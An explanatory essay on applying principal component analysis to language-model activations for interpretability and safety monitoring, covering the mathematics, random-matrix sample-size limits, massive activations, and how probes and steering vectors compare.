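# What principal component analysis of model activations can reveal about AI safety, and what it misses

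## What is principal component analysis, and what is it applied to here?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for summarising data with many dimensions. It finds the direction along which the data points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it along which the remaining spread is largest, and so on until no spread is left. Karl Pearson devised the method in 1901, and Harold Hotelling independently developed and named it in the 1930s. Geneticists and atmospheric scientists use it to plot or compress large tables of measurements. AI safety researchers apply it to a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. They hope a few directions among those numbers will track things worth monitoring or changing, such as whether a model is about to refuse a request, whether its answer is deceptive, or which character it is playing.

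### Activations as a table of numbers

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. Most models in this field are transformers, whose layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research, describes how each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its result back. The activation at a given layer is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of every attention block (which moves information between tokens) and every feed-forward block (which transforms each token's vector separately) up to that point. Some newer designs differ. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka,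 2026) lists GLM-5.3-Flash with a residual path of four streams instead of one.

To run PCA, a researcher picks a layer, collects n activations of length d, and stacks them as the rows of an n-by-d matrix. d is typically several thousand. It is 2,560 in Google's small Gemma 3 4B and 8,192 in the model that *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) examines. n varies far more, from a handful of prompts to millions of tokens. When n is smaller than d, the centred data can vary along at most n − 1 directions, and PCA returns those directions even if a new sample would give different ones. The researcher also has to decide which tokens to use. Many studies take the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, while others average over the whole response.

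### The procedure

PCA begins by computing the mean activation m and subtracting it from every row. What the inputs have in common disappears at this step, and only their differences remain. The next step is to form the d-by-d covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ,

whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate and whose other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. For any unit vector w, the variance of the data along w equals wᵀCw. The w that makes this largest is an eigenvector of C, meaning that multiplying it by C only rescales it: Cw = λw. The factor λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance along w. Ranking the eigenvectors by eigenvalue gives the first principal component, the second, and so on. Projecting a centred activation onto a component, by taking the inner product of the two, then gives one number, its score.

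For example, the four two-dimensional activations A = (9, 5), B = (1, 1), C = (6, 1) and D = (4, 5) have mean (5, 3). Their covariance matrix has 8.5 and 4 on the diagonal and 3 in both entries off the diagonal. Its eigenvectors are (2, 1)/√5, with eigenvalue 10, and (1, −2)/√5, with eigenvalue 2.5.

| Activation | Minus the mean | Score on first component | Score on second component |
|---|---|---|---|
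| A (9, 5) | (4, 2) | 4.47 | 0 |
| B (1, 1) | (−4, −2) | −4.47 | 0 |
| C (6, 1) | (1, −2) | 0 | 2.24 |
| D (4, 5) | (−1, 2) | 0 | −2.24 |

The total variance is 12.5, so the first component accounts for 10/12.5, or 80% of it. This share is called the explained variance. Researchers often choose a share in advance and count how many components they need to reach it. For instance, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts the components needed to explain 80% of the variance in activations from refusals, and finds that it takes substantially more components for refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones.

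The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so (−2, −1)/√5 would have served equally well in the example above. A researcher who wants high scores to mean "more of the concept" has to choose the sign using labelled examples, as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) does by majority rule at each layer. The result also depends on scale. If the second coordinate of all four points is multiplied by 10, the first component lies almost exactly along the second axis and accounts for 98% of the variance. More generally, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that PCA needs an inner product, which defines length and angle, before it can rank directions.

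### Three different inputs

"The first principal component of the activations" can come from quite different matrices in different papers. In the simplest case, the rows are activations pooled over ordinary text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with five million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of ten models, and found that the first component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle layers. They attribute this to extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. PCA on pooled text finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most overall, and nothing in the procedure favors directions related to honesty or harm.

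A second approach builds the contrast of interest into the data. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) ran the model on pairs of inputs that differ mainly in one respect, such as an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest, subtracted one activation from the other, and applied PCA to the differences. They called the first component the reading vector and found that 5 to 128 stimuli usually suffice. If every difference were "honest minus dishonest", the shift that all pairs share would be the mean of the data, and PCA would remove it in its first step, which subtracts the mean. Zou and colleagues therefore flip the sign of every other difference, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) gives a version with random signs. Each difference can be written as δ + εᵢ, where δ is the shared shift and εᵢ is whatever else separates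 that pair, with average zero. With random signs, the mean is about zero and the covariance is about δδᵀ plus the covariance of the ε's. The shared shift now counts as variance, and it dominates the first component if its squared length is large compared with the variance of the rest. PCA then finds the most consistent difference between the two sides of the pairs, which can as easily be an accidental one (in length or tone, say) as the intended one.

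The rows can also be averages, one for each item on a list of concepts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters, with 1,200 responses per character. They averaged the activations over the response tokens, keeping full and partial role-play separate, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. Averaging removes most of the variation that comes from topic and wording, so the components mainly reflect differences between characters. Between 4 and 19 components covered 70% of the variance among these vectors, but the components of this "persona space" accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in 18,777 ordinary chat responses. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) does the same with 171 emotion vectors at each of 46 layers in a Gemma model. The leading component, which runs from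 unpleasant to pleasant, has its largest share of the variance at layer 10, at 43%, and falls to about 27% by layer 31. A different list of characters or emotions could produce different leading components.

### Probes, differences in means and steering

Unlike the usual alternatives, PCA uses no labels. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on activations to predict a labelled property. Its prediction is a score, the dot product of the activation and a weight vector w, sometimes with a constant added. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a general tool on image networks and compared them to thermometers because they measure each layer without affecting the model. Developers have since adapted probes into safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026)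 recounts. Suppose that in the example above A and C came from false statements and B and D from true ones. A probe along (0.8, −0.6) gives both false statements 4.2 and both true ones 0.2, which separates them perfectly. The first principal component gives C and D the same score, so it cannot separate the two groups. But a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* scores its probes only on held-out examples and compares the results with 200 reruns on shuffled labels.

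The difference in means is simpler: it is the mean activation of one labelled group minus the mean of the other, and finding its direction requires no fitting. In the example, it is (7.5, 3) − (2.5, 3) = (5, 0). Along this direction, the false statements score 9 and 6 and the true ones score 4 and 1. The order is right, but the gap is narrower than the probe's because the method doesn't account for how activations vary within each group. With paired prompts, the difference in means is the average of the pair differences, which estimates the same δ that PCA on sign-flipped pairs is meant to find.

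Steering means changing a model's activations as it runs to change its behaviour. The most common form adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) writes this as h + a‖h‖w, where h is the activation, w the direction and a the strength relative to the activation's length. Another form removes the activation's component along the direction. Any strong enough change to the activations will disturb a model, whatever its direction, so a fair comparison of directions has to account for this. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at strengths that alter the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

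### Reading a property and causing a behaviour

A direction can be relevant to safety in two ways. Scores along it may track a safety-related property on new data, or changing activations along it may change the related behaviour. Evidence that a direction does one of these is weak evidence that it does the other.

Even showing that a probe reads the intended property is harder than it looks. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the example of a probe meant to report the target object's position. If the target in the training data was always a red mug, a probe that only locates red mugs will still score well on similar data. For causal claims, Zou and colleagues rank the experiments, starting with correlation and moving up to manipulation (stimulating or suppressing the activity), termination (removing it and measuring what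 the model can no longer do) and recovery (putting it back and checking that the ability returns).

Sadeghi and Becker compared how well a direction predicts a concept with how strongly it affects the model's output, using three models of roughly 9 to 12 billion parameters. Their best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction moved the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as far as steering along the difference in means. For sentiment, the two directions had roughly equal effects, so the gap depends on the concept, and two concepts are too few to show what is typical. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into many candidate features. Deleting features that affected both the probe and the model's output flipped that output substantially more often than deleting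 features that only the probe relied on. Many of these probe-only features appear to correlate with the behaviour without driving it, which makes them usable for monitoring while the correlation holds but unsuitable for intervention.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these methods look for straight directions. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, where a large projection onto it means that the model is representing its input as strongly involving furriness. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies three meanings of the hypothesis in use: that the differences between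 matched pairs (king and queen, man and woman) lie along a common line, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. The paper shows that a suitable inner product unifies the three, but in general this is not the Euclidean inner product that PCA uses by default.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong form, such as the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle. The weak form has plenty of support but is very hard to refute, and finding that one feature is linear in one model is little evidence about other features or models. Whether a feature looks linear also depends on how it is defined. In a model trained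 on the board game Othello, linear probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

Yao and colleagues write the additive form of the hypothesis as h = b + Σ xᵢWᵢ, where an activation h is a constant b plus a sum of feature directions Wᵢ, each multiplied by the strength xᵢ of that feature. If the strengths are uncorrelated and the directions are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the covariance matrix is Σ Var(xᵢ) WᵢWᵢᵀ. Its eigenvectors are the feature directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of one feature. As long as no two variances are equal, PCA would then recover every feature that varies, without labels or a prior guess about what to look for. This is a large part of its appeal for safety, where the worrying property may be something nobody has thought to label.

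PCA can isolate individual features only if their directions are at right angles and the features are uncorrelated. Many researchers believe that models store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and principal components blend several features. Components also blend features that are correlated. Even when both assumptions hold, PCA ranks features by how much they vary in the chosen data, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect that the features that matter for safety vary most.

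## What does PCA guarantee in thousands of dimensions?

PCA's best-known guarantee is the Eckart–Young theorem, which Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936. Among all k-dimensional subspaces, the one spanned by the first k principal components has the smallest error, meaning the average squared distance between each centred activation and its projection onto the subspace. By Pythagoras' theorem, a centred activation's squared length equals the squared length of its projection plus its squared distance from that projection, so the subspace that keeps the most variance also has the smallest error. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) gives the variance kept as λ₁ + … + λₖ, the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. The error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. For the four activations in the earlier example, keeping one component leaves an average squared error of 2.5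 out of a total variance of 12.5.

This guarantee holds for any table of numbers. But the theorem depends only on how much the data vary along each direction, so dropping a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers adds almost no error if activations vary little along it. The guarantee also covers only flat subspaces. When the data lie near a curved surface, PCA finds the best flat approximation to it, as *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) points out.

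The theorem also has no bearing on what a direction does inside the model. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained vectors to add to a model's activations and found only 1–2% of their squared length in the subspace of the top 10% of principal components, compared with about 10% for a random vector. High-variance directions may still affect the output, as an example in the same paper shows. Suppose the ideal change is (c, 1) in half of all contexts and (−c, 1) in the other half, with the first coordinate as the principal component. The best constant vector is then (0, 1), which has nothing along the principal component, even though the ideal change in each context can lie mostly along it.

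### Dependence on units

Rescaling one coordinate changes the components, as the earlier example showed, and undoing the rescaling doesn't restore them. Halving the first coordinate of the four activations changes the first component from (0.89, 0.45) to (0.48, 0.87). Converting it back to the old units gives (0.74, 0.67), so the two analyses give different directions. A common remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (0.71, 0.71) here and for any other two positively correlated coordinates.

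Activations have no stated units, but their scale can be as arbitrary as the choice of units for measuring height. In a simple feed-forward network, doubling a hidden coordinate and halving every weight applied to it would change the principal components without changing the outputs.

### The sample and the population

The Eckart–Young theorem describes the activations a researcher has collected, but a monitor or steering vector has to work on activations the model hasn't computed yet. The relevant covariance is therefore the population covariance Σ, taken over the whole distribution of inputs, whereas PCA uses the sample covariance C from n activations. If the dimension d is fixed, C approaches Σ as n grows, but the two can differ greatly when d is in the thousands and n is of similar size.

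Suppose the data are pure noise, with d independent coordinates that each have variance 1. Every eigenvalue of Σ is then 1, and no direction is special. In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed that when d and n are both large and their ratio γ = d/n is fixed, the non-zero eigenvalues of C spread out between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)². For d = 4,096 and n = 512, γ is 8. About 3,600 eigenvalues are zero and the other 512 or so lie between 3.3 and 14.7. The first principal component appears to have almost 15 times its true variance, and the ranked eigenvalues decline smoothly, as they might if the data had structure.

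To find out when PCA can recover a real direction from such noise, statisticians use the spiked covariance model, Σ = I + θuuᵀ. The variance is 1 + θ along one direction u (the spike) and 1 along every other. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, derives the main results. If θ is greater than √γ, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the noise and settles at (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ). The squared cosine between the first principal component and u is then

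(1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ).

If θ is at or below √γ, the largest eigenvalue stays at the upper edge of the noise and the cosine between the first component and u is zero. This threshold is called the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. PCA therefore needs more than d/θ² activations for its first component to align with u at all.

With d = 4,096 and θ = 4, the threshold is 256 activations:

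| Activations (n) | γ | Upper edge of noise | Largest sample eigenvalue | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 512 | 8 | 14.7 | 15 | 0.41 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 0.87 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 0.98 |

These are limits for large d and n, but Baron's simulations with 2,000 dimensions match them closely. The spike here accounts for only 0.12% of the population variance, so a direction can be real and recoverable even if it explains little of the variance.

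A cosine of 0.41 is far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But the component is still a poor estimate of u. Five sixths of its squared length is orthogonal to u, so steering along it would mostly push the activations in irrelevant directions. The error affects reading less than steering, since scores on new data would correlate at 0.63 with the underlying signal, compared with 0.89 for scores along u itself.

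The sample eigenvalue is even more misleading. At n = 512 it is 15, but new activations would have a variance of only about 1.7 along the first component. Measuring the variance on held-out activations reveals the discrepancy. Baron also describes a formula by Ledoit, Péché and Wolf that uses only the sample spectrum to shrink the sample eigenvalues towards their held-out values. It leaves the directions unchanged, because without prior knowledge there is no better guess.

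Papers that apply this theory to AI models don't always state the threshold correctly. *A Random Matrix Theory of Masked Self-Supervised Regression* (2026) gives the classical value, √γ. *EigenShield* (2025), a defence for vision-language models, gives (1 + √γ)², and *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 + √γ. In the example, these two incorrect values would raise the minimum sample from 256 activations to 4,096 and 455 respectively. The error doesn't affect a researcher who only compares sample eigenvalues with the noise edge, but it does matter to one planning how much data to collect.

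Labels remove the threshold. Suppose the differences between paired prompts are a shared shift δ plus isotropic noise, and θ is the squared length of δ. PCA on the sign-flipped differences follows the formula above. The plain average of the differences has a squared cosine with δ of 1/(1 + γ/θ), the same formula without the penalty in the numerator. At n = 512, the average gives a cosine of 0.58 and PCA gives 0.41. At n = 100, the average gives 0.30 and PCA recovers nothing. By n = 40,960, the two are almost equal.

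In practice the shared shift is often much stronger than in this example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed differences in means from growing samples and compared each with the difference from all 500 pairs. For most datasets the cosine passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which inflates the agreement. After correcting for this with the formula for averages, the cosine with the true difference is still about 0.93 at 150 pairs. A strong shift would also explain how Zou and colleagues found reading vectors by PCA from only 5 to 128 stimuli. With 128 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, PCA reaches a cosine of 0.9 if δ is about 18% as long as the typical noise in one difference.

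### Components with similar variances

The spiked model has one special direction. Real spectra have many eigenvalues, some of them close together, and the usual tool for this case is the Davis–Kahan theorem. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that needs only the population eigenvalues. If φ is the angle between the j-th sample component and the j-th population component, then

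sin φ ≤ 2‖C − Σ‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

The numerator is twice C's largest error in the variance along any direction. The denominator is the gap between the j-th eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue.

The gap matters because a component is defined only by having more variance than the alternatives. Suppose two directions have population variances of 5 and 2, and sampling error adds a spurious covariance of 0.1 between them. The first component turns by 1.9°. If the variances are 5 and 4.9, the same error turns it by 32°. If they are equal, every direction in the plane has the same variance, and sampling error alone determines which one PCA returns first.

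The plane can be stable even when the two components inside it are not. Yu and colleagues' general theorem covers a block of neighbouring components, and only the gaps at the two ends of the block enter the bound. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) also distinguishes between components that cannot be separated using a sample and a subspace that can be recovered from it. In interpretability, "the third component" may therefore stand for different things in two samples, or at two layers, because components with similar variances have swapped or mixed. Comparing the subspaces that several components span avoids this problem. The sample eigenvalues do not reliably show which components are well separated, because sampling spreads out even eigenvalues that are equal in the population.

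Davis–Kahan is a worst-case bound and is often loose. In the spiked example with 512 activations, C overstates the variance along some directions by more than 13, while the gap is 4. This puts the bound on the sine above 6, which is uninformative because a sine can't exceed 1. With 40,960 activations, the bound is at least 0.37, more than twice the actual sine of 0.17.

### Effective rank

So far the noise has been equally strong in all 4,096 dimensions. If most of the variance lies in a few directions instead, PCA needs far fewer samples. The effective rank measures how spread out the variance is. It is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, r = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/λ₁, or equivalently 1 divided by the fraction of variance that the first component explains. In 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank is 4,096 for isotropic noise and 8.9 for a spectrum that decays as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and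 so on.

Vladimir Koltchinskii and Karim Lounici showed in 2017 that for Gaussian data, the typical size of ‖C − Σ‖, the error in the sample covariance, is proportional to λ₁ times the larger of √(r/n) and r/n. The formula doesn't include the dimension d, only the number of activations n, the largest eigenvalue λ₁, and the effective rank r, which is the total variance divided by λ₁. With 512 activations, the larger term is √(r/n) = 0.13 for the decaying spectrum and r/n = 8 for isotropic noise. The variance of real activations can be even more concentrated than in the decaying spectrum. Delisle and Tan's first components explain 70% or more of the variance, which implies an effective rank of 1.4 or less.

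The spiked model gives a similar result for very large spikes. The squared cosine is then close to 1/(1 + d/(nθ)), so accuracy depends on the dimension divided by the product of sample size and spike size. *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (Marron, 2013) finds that this ratio governs the accuracy of sample components more generally. In 4,096 dimensions, ten samples are enough to estimate the direction of a Gaussian spike with 70% of the variance to a cosine of 0.98. Marron also warns that with very small samples, the scores along the estimated direction may not converge to the true scores, even when the direction itself converges to the true one as the dimension grows.

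A low effective rank mainly helps the first few components. It makes the error small relative to λ₁, but a later component has a much smaller eigenvalue and smaller gaps. A large-sample formula that T. W. Anderson published in 1963 makes the comparison concrete. For Gaussian data, the expected squared sine of the angle between the j-th sample and population components is about

(1/n) Σₖ λⱼλₖ/(λⱼ − λₖ)²,

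summed over all other components k. For the spectrum 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, this comes to 10.5/n for the first component and 379/n for the tenth. The tenth needs 36 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. If a safety-relevant direction is the tenth component or the hundredth, a stable first component is no evidence that the sample was large enough to find it.

### Do activations meet the assumptions?

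The theory assumes independent samples, but tokens from one text are far from independent. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) projected each activation from two language models onto the span of the activations before it. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of an activation's variance. In 4,096 dimensions, 500 independent random vectors would explain about 12% of the variance by chance, so most of the explained variance reflects real dependence.

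Suppose scores along some direction have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, decaying geometrically with distance. By a rough calculation, 10,000 tokens then estimate the variance along that direction about as well as 1,050 independent ones. The n in the formulas should therefore be much smaller than the number of tokens. For properties that stay constant through a text, such as its language or topic, it is closer to the number of texts. Studies that take one activation per prompt are less affected by this dependence, although prompts from a single template are not independent draws from normal use.

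Lubana and colleagues also found that correlations between activations depend on position in the text, and that the activations occupy more dimensions as the context grows. Researchers therefore have to choose which population of activations the components should describe. Components computed from short prompts may be accurate for those prompts but wrong for the later part of a long conversation.

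More text may not help at all if it reuses the same words. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) analyses a simplified sequence model with a finite vocabulary and finds a detection threshold that remains even with infinite data. A signal weaker than this threshold does not show up in the first component of the population covariance. Because the result comes from a simplified model, it does not give a minimum signal strength for real networks, but it shows that the standard threshold, which falls to zero as n grows, can be too low for language.

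Heavy tails cause a different problem. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) states the Marchenko–Pastur theorem for vectors whose coordinates are independent and identically distributed, with bounded moments of order slightly above four, a condition that limits how often extreme values occur. The massive activations that Delisle and Tan describe are rare and very large. Suppose one token in 500 has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, and everything else is noise with variance 1. That coordinate then has a variance of about 2,000, or a third of the total in 4,096 dimensions, and the true first component points along it. But a sample of 100 tokens has an 82% chance of containing no such token. The guarantee that ten samples give accurate components therefore holds for a Gaussian spike, which contributes a little to every sample, but not for this one.

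The assumption of isotropic noise is probably the least realistic. Baron calls the spiked model an idealisation and gives Marchenko and Pastur's more general equation, which relates the sample spectrum to any population spectrum. The difference matters when counting eigenvalues above the isotropic edge. For example, 4,096 independent coordinates, half with variance 0.2 and half with variance 1.8, have an average variance of 1. With 40,960 samples, the isotropic edge is 1.73, and roughly a thousand sample eigenvalues exceed it even though the coordinates share no pattern. Conversely, a meaningful direction with a variance of 1.5 among coordinates with a variance of 0.2 would fall below that edge.

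### Random-matrix studies of language models

Even when all the assumptions of Marchenko–Pastur theory hold, an eigenvalue above the edge is evidence only against pure isotropic noise, and an eigenvalue in the bulk below the edge may belong to a real direction that the sample was too small to detect. For example, the spike with θ = 4 is in the bulk at 200 activations and above the edge at 512, with no change to the model. The theory therefore only partly supports the practice, used in several recent studies, of treating eigenvalues above the edge as signal and those below it as noise.

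EigenTrack, by Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, detects hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported statements. As a model generates text, EigenTrack stacks the model's most recent activations from several layers into a matrix and computes 22 statistics of the spectrum, including the leading eigenvalues, the gaps between them, and the spectrum's distance from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled examples, turns the sequence of statistics into a warning. The tests covered Llama, Qwen, Mistral and LLaVa models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

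The best version of the detector scored 0.82 to 0.94 at detecting hallucinations. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama model it scored 0.894, against 0.871 for the best competing method. It also scored 0.86 to 0.96 at telling general web questions from questions about European law, which stood in for unfamiliar inputs. On that task, its advantage on the same Llama model was negligible, with a score of 0.924 against 0.921 for an older method called ODIN.

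These results show that spectra contain usable information, but not that activations follow the Marchenko–Pastur law when a model hallucinates. Ettori and colleagues argue that activations should follow it because layer normalisation centres them and training leaves their coordinates only weakly correlated. But normalising each token's vector doesn't make its coordinates or successive tokens independent. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models also use a variant that doesn't centre the vector.

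The window sizes make the claim even harder to believe. With 30 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the law puts all the non-zero eigenvalues between about 114 and 161, so the largest would be only 1.4 times the smallest. That is hard to reconcile with middle layers where one component holds 70% of the variance. The observed differences also only partly fit the noise hypothesis. Hallucinated responses were closer to the noise distribution and had higher spectral entropy, as the hypothesis predicts, but they also had more variance in their leading eigenvalues, which it doesn't predict. The classifier learns from labels, so it can use distance from a reference curve even if the curve doesn't describe noise. It may also have learned something other than hallucination, since the hallucinated examples came from asking a model questions unrelated to the passage it had been given.

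*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) describes a companion method, RMT-KD, that uses the same division to shrink models. It estimates the noise edge for a layer's activations, keeps only the directions above it, retrains the smaller network to imitate the previous one, and moves on to the next layer. RMT-KD removed 80.9% of the parameters in BERT-base, an early language model with 110 million parameters, and raised its accuracy by 1.8%, averaged over three text classification tasks. It removed 47.7% of the parameters in ResNet-50, an image model, and raised its accuracy by 0.7%.

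RMT-KD's results don't establish that the discarded directions were noise. The researcher sets the noise level by choosing a quantile of the observed eigenvalues, with the best results near the median, so the data alone don't determine the edge. The retraining after each cut could also restore information that the cut removed. A direct test would keep the same number of directions from the bulk instead, retrain in the same way and compare the results. Even a clear result in the method's favor would show only that the discarded directions were unnecessary for the task. Classifying film reviews as positive or negative requires very little of what a language model represents, so a direction related to deception could disappear without any loss of accuracy. In a longer thesis, Ettori acknowledges that deep networks "rarely behave like pure noise" and treats the random-matrix laws as reference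 points.

Outliers can also come from how a model allocates attention. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) studies attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in a text, that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Using sixteen texts of 512 tokens, Kim and colleagues took the outputs of the attention layers in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters and looked for the pattern across token positions with the most variance. This pattern often aligned with the attention going to sink tokens, far more than expected by chance. The learned gate after each attention layer weakened both the alignment and the outliers. Kim and colleagues treat the BBP threshold as an idealised reference because a learned gate changes the noise as well as the signal. Their analysis finds patterns over positions, whereas PCA on activations finds directions,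 but each outlier in the spiked model has both, so a strong outlier in activation space may reflect where attention goes by default.

The best evidence that departures from random-matrix predictions mark learned structure comes from weights. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. The noise model is well founded for weights because they start training as independent random numbers, whose spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. Activations don't start out this way, because even in an untrained network they inherit the correlations of the input text.

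Staats and colleagues compared each weight matrix's singular vectors (the input directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks independently) with the principal components of the activations entering the same layer. The two sets often matched where the singular values fell outside the range predicted for a random matrix, with cosines above 0.5 in one BERT matrix. Inside that range, the match was much weaker. They then deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage, as the signal-and-noise picture suggests. But in some of Pythia's feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle.

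Fine-tuning made the smallest singular values of BERT's weight matrices more important. Accuracy hardly changed when Staats and colleagues deleted these values before fine-tuning the model to answer yes-or-no questions, but it fell sharply when they deleted them afterwards. They suggest that compressing an aligned model in this way could erase its alignment, though they didn't test that. A small singular value in a weight matrix is also not the same as a small variance in the activations. Still, what BERT learned in fine-tuning depended on the directions that a ranking by size would discard first.

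## Do the largest components hold what matters to the model?

In the middle layers of many language models, the component with the most variance mainly reflects which tokens' activations contain a few enormous values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these values and defined a massive activation as a single coordinate of an activation vector whose magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median in that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the median magnitude is about 0.2 and the largest value is about 2,600. A text contains at most four massive activations in this model, in two fixed coordinates at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2, stay almost constant through the middle layers and shrink in the last few.

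PCA on pooled text measures variance across tokens, so a value that hardly changes from one text to the next can still dominate the variance. If a fraction p of tokens has the value M in some coordinate and the rest are near zero, that coordinate has a variance of about p(1 − p)M². With M = 2,600 and one such token in every 128, the variance is about 52,000. If the model has 4,096 coordinates and the others each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances add up to about 1,000, so the one coordinate accounts for 98% of the total.

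Delisle and Tan tracked the effect across the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. They also ran the same text through three untrained copies with random weights.

| Position in Pythia-160M | First component, trained (% of variance) | Second component, trained | First component, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.5–4.9 |
| Layer 1 | 21.0 | 4.7 | 4.2–4.9 |
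| Layer 2 | 59.4 | 2.5 | 3.9–5.0 |
| Layer 4 | 93.3 | 0.7 | 3.8–4.6 |
| Layer 8 | 87.3 | 1.2 | 4.1–4.5 |
| Layer 10 | 45.4 | 8.0 | 4.0–4.5 |
| After final normalisation | 6.0 | 2.2 | 3.9–4.1 |

Training raises the first component's share of the variance by about 88 percentage points, from the 4–5% that the text and architecture produce alone. Just before the model predicts the next token, a normalisation step rescales every token's vector, and the share falls to 6%.

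### What the dominant component does

The model needs its massive activations, but only as constants. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set each one to its average over many texts, accuracy didn't change. Massive activations draw attention to the tokens that contain them, making those tokens the attention sinks described earlier. Attention to these tokens adds a nearly constant term to the output of each attention block. Models that Sun and colleagues trained with an explicit constant of this kind did not develop massive activations.

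Delisle and Tan ran a similar test on the whole first component. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing every token's score with the overall mean raised perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss) from 13 to 100. Replacing each score with the mean for the token's position in the text had no measurable effect. GPT-2 and two Gemma models behaved much the same way. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, perplexity rose from 13 to about 4,600 with the overall mean and to 85 with the position mean, probably because the model's massive activations are not confined to fixed positions.

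The component holds almost no information about a text's content. In Pythia-1.4B, its scores correlate above 0.999 with the length of the activation vector. Delisle and Tan also trained probes on four text classification tasks, including sentiment and news topic, in eight models. Average accuracy was 79–86% with the full activations and changed by less than 0.2 points when they removed the first component. Probes that used only the first component reached 38–40%, little better than the roughly 35% expected from random guessing. A direction can therefore have the most variance in a layer and be indispensable to the model, yet be useless for detecting the properties a safety researcher cares about.

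### How preparing the data changes the answer

Since a handful of tokens produce the dominant component, the choice of tokens largely determines what PCA finds. Delisle and Tan refitted PCA after leaving out the first token of each text:

| Model | First component, all tokens (%) | First component, without first token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4 | 88.2 |
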